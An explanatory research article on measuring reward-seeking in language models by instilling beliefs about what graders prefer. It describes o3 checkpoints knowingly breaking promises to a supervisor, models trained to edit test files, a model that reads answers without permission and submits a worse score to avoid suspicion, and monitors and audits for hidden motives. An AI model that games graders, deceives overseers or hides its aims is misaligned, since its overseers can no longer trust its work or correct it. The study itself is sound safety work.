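$$\text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here f is a feature of the code, such as comprehensions, and ¬f is the alternative. G is the grader and D is the opposing authority. The first term is how often the first copy's code has the feature, and the second term is how often the second copy's code has it.

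If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that favoured users to the same degree would use them in 30% and 80%, a gap of −50 points. If the documents only primed the model to use comprehensions, both copies would use them more and the gap would stay near zero.

The gap only compares how much a model cares about its grader with how much it cares about its users. It would be zero for a model that cared a great deal about both equally, so a gap of zero doesn't show that a model is indifferent to its grader.

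The team often reports the gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), because a rate already near 0 or 100% can't move much further in that direction. The 50-point gap in the example is about 2.2 in log-odds.

### The grader's pull on o3 during training

The main experiment used three matters of coding style with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors gracefully or stops at once. It set four authorities against each other in pairs: the grader, the developers who use AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and, as a control, a fictional EU law. In one document, a speaker at a staff meeting quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on why double quotation marks are "a commitment". The documents describe what the authorities want but never how AI models behave, because a model could copy that behaviour without caring what anyone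 wants.

The team applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run meant to make o3 more capable, which included no safety training. It finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three authorities grew during the run. The gaps among those three stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

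Højmark and colleagues infer that training made the model more sensitive to the grader specifically, not to authorities in general. The flat gaps are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If the grader's preferences always influenced the model twice as much as anyone else's, and later checkpoints recalled the documents twice as often, the gap between the grader and users would double. The gap between users and OpenAI's leadership would stay at zero, even though the model's motives hadn't changed.

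Later checkpoints recalled the documents more often. On the ten evaluations with a moral conflict in the background, about 11% of the late checkpoint's longest stretches of reasoning mentioned an authority's preference, compared with 1% for the early one. The team therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning correctly recalled a preference. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pairing with the grader. But the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten evaluations, so this comparison rests on few cases.

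An answer also passes the filter if its reasoning mentions only one authority. In one published example, the late checkpoint's reasoning mentions that graders like single quotation marks but not that OpenAI's leadership wants double ones, and the checkpoint uses single ones. This matches the grader's preference, but nothing in the reasoning suggests that the model chose the grader over the leadership. Thinking of the grader first might be part of caring about its approval. It might also happen because people who write about code often mention graders and seldom mention chief executives. The team proposes testing a conflict between the grader and Python's official style guide, which is just as closely associated with code, but hasn't yet done so.

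The gap clearly grew on short Python problems and on a task that involved a promise. On programming exercises in a realistic working environment, the probability that it had grown was only 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the authority.

### Keeping a promise and finishing a task

The team also wrote documents about honesty, because using single quotation marks is harmless. In one version, the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

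The test was a coding task that the model could finish only with a certain editing tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often it made the promise and then broke it.

| What the documents said | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

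For the early checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high with the first kind of document as with the second. For the late checkpoint, they were nearly 70 times as high. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model had to falsify a regulatory report or face bad consequences.

Before any finetuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as it did after finetuning on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task. Perhaps it already believed this about the grader, in which case only the other documents gave it new information. The early checkpoint became much more honest after finetuning on either set of documents. The team suspects that training on so much text about honesty was enough to cause this. But both copies were trained on text about honesty and promises, so this doesn't explain the difference between the rows.

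In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It works out that the honest answer would fail the unit tests, and writes, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." It then makes the promise and breaks it. METR's tests of the released o3 didn't settle whether its cheating was a habit or came from a motive to score well. A habit of finishing tasks by any means shouldn't depend on what the model believes about its grader, so a motive explains the new results better, at least for the late checkpoint. This training run included no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model would have behaved.

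### Models whose motives are known

If the measure works, it should find a motive that researchers have put into a model on purpose. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. They did this as follows:

1. Give the model tasks in which the three authorities want different things, and tell it to act for one of them.
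2. Keep only the runs in which its final action matches what that authority wants.
3. Have the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the authority appears as its own goal and not as an instruction.
4. Train the model on the rewritten runs.

On short Python problems, every version's gaps pointed to the right authority. The version that pleased graders, for example, had a gap of 81 points against users for comprehensions. But on the three other evaluations, the version that was supposed to please users slightly favoured the grader. The team attributes this to that version's training rather than to the measure. This explanation would be weak on its own, because it doubts the answer used to check the measure, but independent evidence supports it. When asked directly whom it tried to please, the user version named users on 82% of questions, while the grader version named the grader on 99%.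 The unmodified model also leaned towards the grader, and training the user version had shifted it towards users. The change in a model's gap after training may therefore be more reliable than whether the gap is above or below zero.

The team also tested two models from Redwood Research, which had rewarded them for passing coding tests without checking how they passed. Both had learned to edit the test files. The table gives the grader gap for comprehensions in percentage points, averaged over the three opposing authorities.

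| Model | Before training to cheat | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

Redwood's researchers separately had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply than Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a habit of editing them can't explain why these models also began to follow the grader's preferences about lists. They acted more like the Radioman who goes out for batteries, because they adopted a new way to get a high score once they believed it would work.

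### What a large gap leaves open

A model may seek approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. The method doesn't distinguish these motives, and the team's definition of reward-seeking covers both. Changing a different belief could separate them. If documents convinced a model that scores no longer affected its training or release, a model that sought approval only as a means should stop trying to match the grader's preferences, while one that sought high scores for their own sake should keep trying.

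Finetuning can also change more than beliefs. The three versions of gpt-oss-120b did what their chosen authority wanted in 67–72% of test cases before training on any documents, but only 37–46% afterwards. They still favoured that authority about three times as often as either of the others, but the procedure had weakened the motive it was meant to measure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reports that models trained on documents about a single false fact also become worse at telling real things from invented ones.

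Sutradhar and Roger propose training one model on documents about thousands of facts, with each document's fact stated in a marked part of the prompt. Researchers could then give the model a new belief by writing it in that part. After training on 10,000 facts, a small model presented an unfamiliar false fact as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, compared with 9% before. Both conditions in a comparison could use the same weights, so side effects of finetuning would be less likely to differ between them. But the model gave up these beliefs more easily when challenged than beliefs from ordinary document training, and a capable model might learn to recognise the marked part of the prompt as a test.

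Asking a model what it believes may not reveal the belief, because the model's motives can also affect its answer. Højmark and colleagues taught the model version that pleased OpenAI's leadership that EU law prefers comprehensions and that the leadership prefers loops. When they asked it 312 times which one EU law prefers, it answered correctly 31% of the time. In 18% of its answers, it recalled both preferences, considered what the leadership would want to hear, and named loops. A researcher who saw only the final answers might have concluded that it had never learned what EU law prefers.

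A model might also follow the grader because it regards the grader as an expert. One of the documents says that graders treat comprehensions as "a strong signal of Python expertise", whereas the documents about users describe a popular convention and those about OpenAI's leadership describe a company policy. A model that only wanted to write good code could reasonably give most weight to the expert. This explanation is less plausible for the broken promises, since the model called its own plan a deception. An experimenter could test it with documents that say the grader favours single quotation marks because of a programming error. A model that respects the grader's judgement should ignore that preference, but a model that wants the score should still follow it.

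### When a grader's scores predict what a model does

A 2025 study by Samuel Marks and others, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, had already used documents in a related way. According to Højmark and colleagues, it gave models beliefs about what reward models prefer and found that the models then generalised to behave accordingly.

Such generalisation is most informative when training covers only part of what a model believes. Suppose a model reads about ten harmless quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to numbered lists, and training then rewards it for exploiting five of them. If it begins to exploit the other five, practice can't be the reason, because training never rewarded it for exploiting those. A motive to get high scores, together with what it has read, would explain why it exploits all ten.

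If a model is motivated to get high scores and has correct beliefs about how the grader awards them, the grader's scores predict its behaviour even on matters that never came up in training, because the model will keep following the scoring rule. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, had no beliefs about its reward, so the reward function stopped predicting its route once the coin moved.

The prediction depends on what the model believes about the scores, and that belief may be wrong. Højmark and colleagues invented a grader preference about quotation marks, and the o3 checkpoints often followed it. Someone who knew the real grader's scores but not what the models had read would have predicted their quotation marks poorly. The scores also can't show that the model has this motive.

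Auditors of an unfamiliar model have a harder task, because they don't know which motive to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for practising this task. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users too readily or favouring a particular country, and doesn't disclose it when asked. An automated investigator had more success with models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents than with those that learned it from demonstrations. A motive that researchers implanted with documents may therefore be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training.

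### Knowing about a grader without serving it

A model must represent its grader to be reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues' sense, but representing the grader doesn't mean it cares about the score, just as a student may know that her examiner dislikes semicolons and use them anyway.

Developers now use system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks, to report what their models know about graders. Højmark and colleagues review several from Anthropic. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and adjusted their work accordingly. A monitor that reads the model's activations found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Unlike the 5% figure, which measures only awareness, the adjusted work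 is also evidence of a motive, though a model might make the same adjustments because it takes the grader's checks as a guide to what the user needs.

A model's written reasoning can leave out its motive as well as its awareness. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions came without any written reasoning about it.

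A model that knows it may be checked can also use that knowledge for something other than getting the highest score. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A simple desire for the highest score doesn't explain this, though a desire to keep a good score without being caught might.

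Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5 come closer to showing that awareness affects behaviour. Probes showed that the model represents easily exploited training environments differently from hard-to-exploit ones, and this difference grew during training. When the researchers steered against the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) treat these as results about awareness, not direct measurements of reward-seeking.

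That caution seems right. Steering may have lowered the reward by making the model worse at its work. The researchers could check this by steering equally hard in an unrelated direction. A model that wants to follow instructions might also use its knowledge of the grader to work out the right format for an answer, and lose reward when steering removes that knowledge. This steering changes whether the model thinks about a grader at all. To find out whether Fable 5 wants the grader's approval, an experimenter would have to leave that awareness in place and change only what the model believes the grader rewards.
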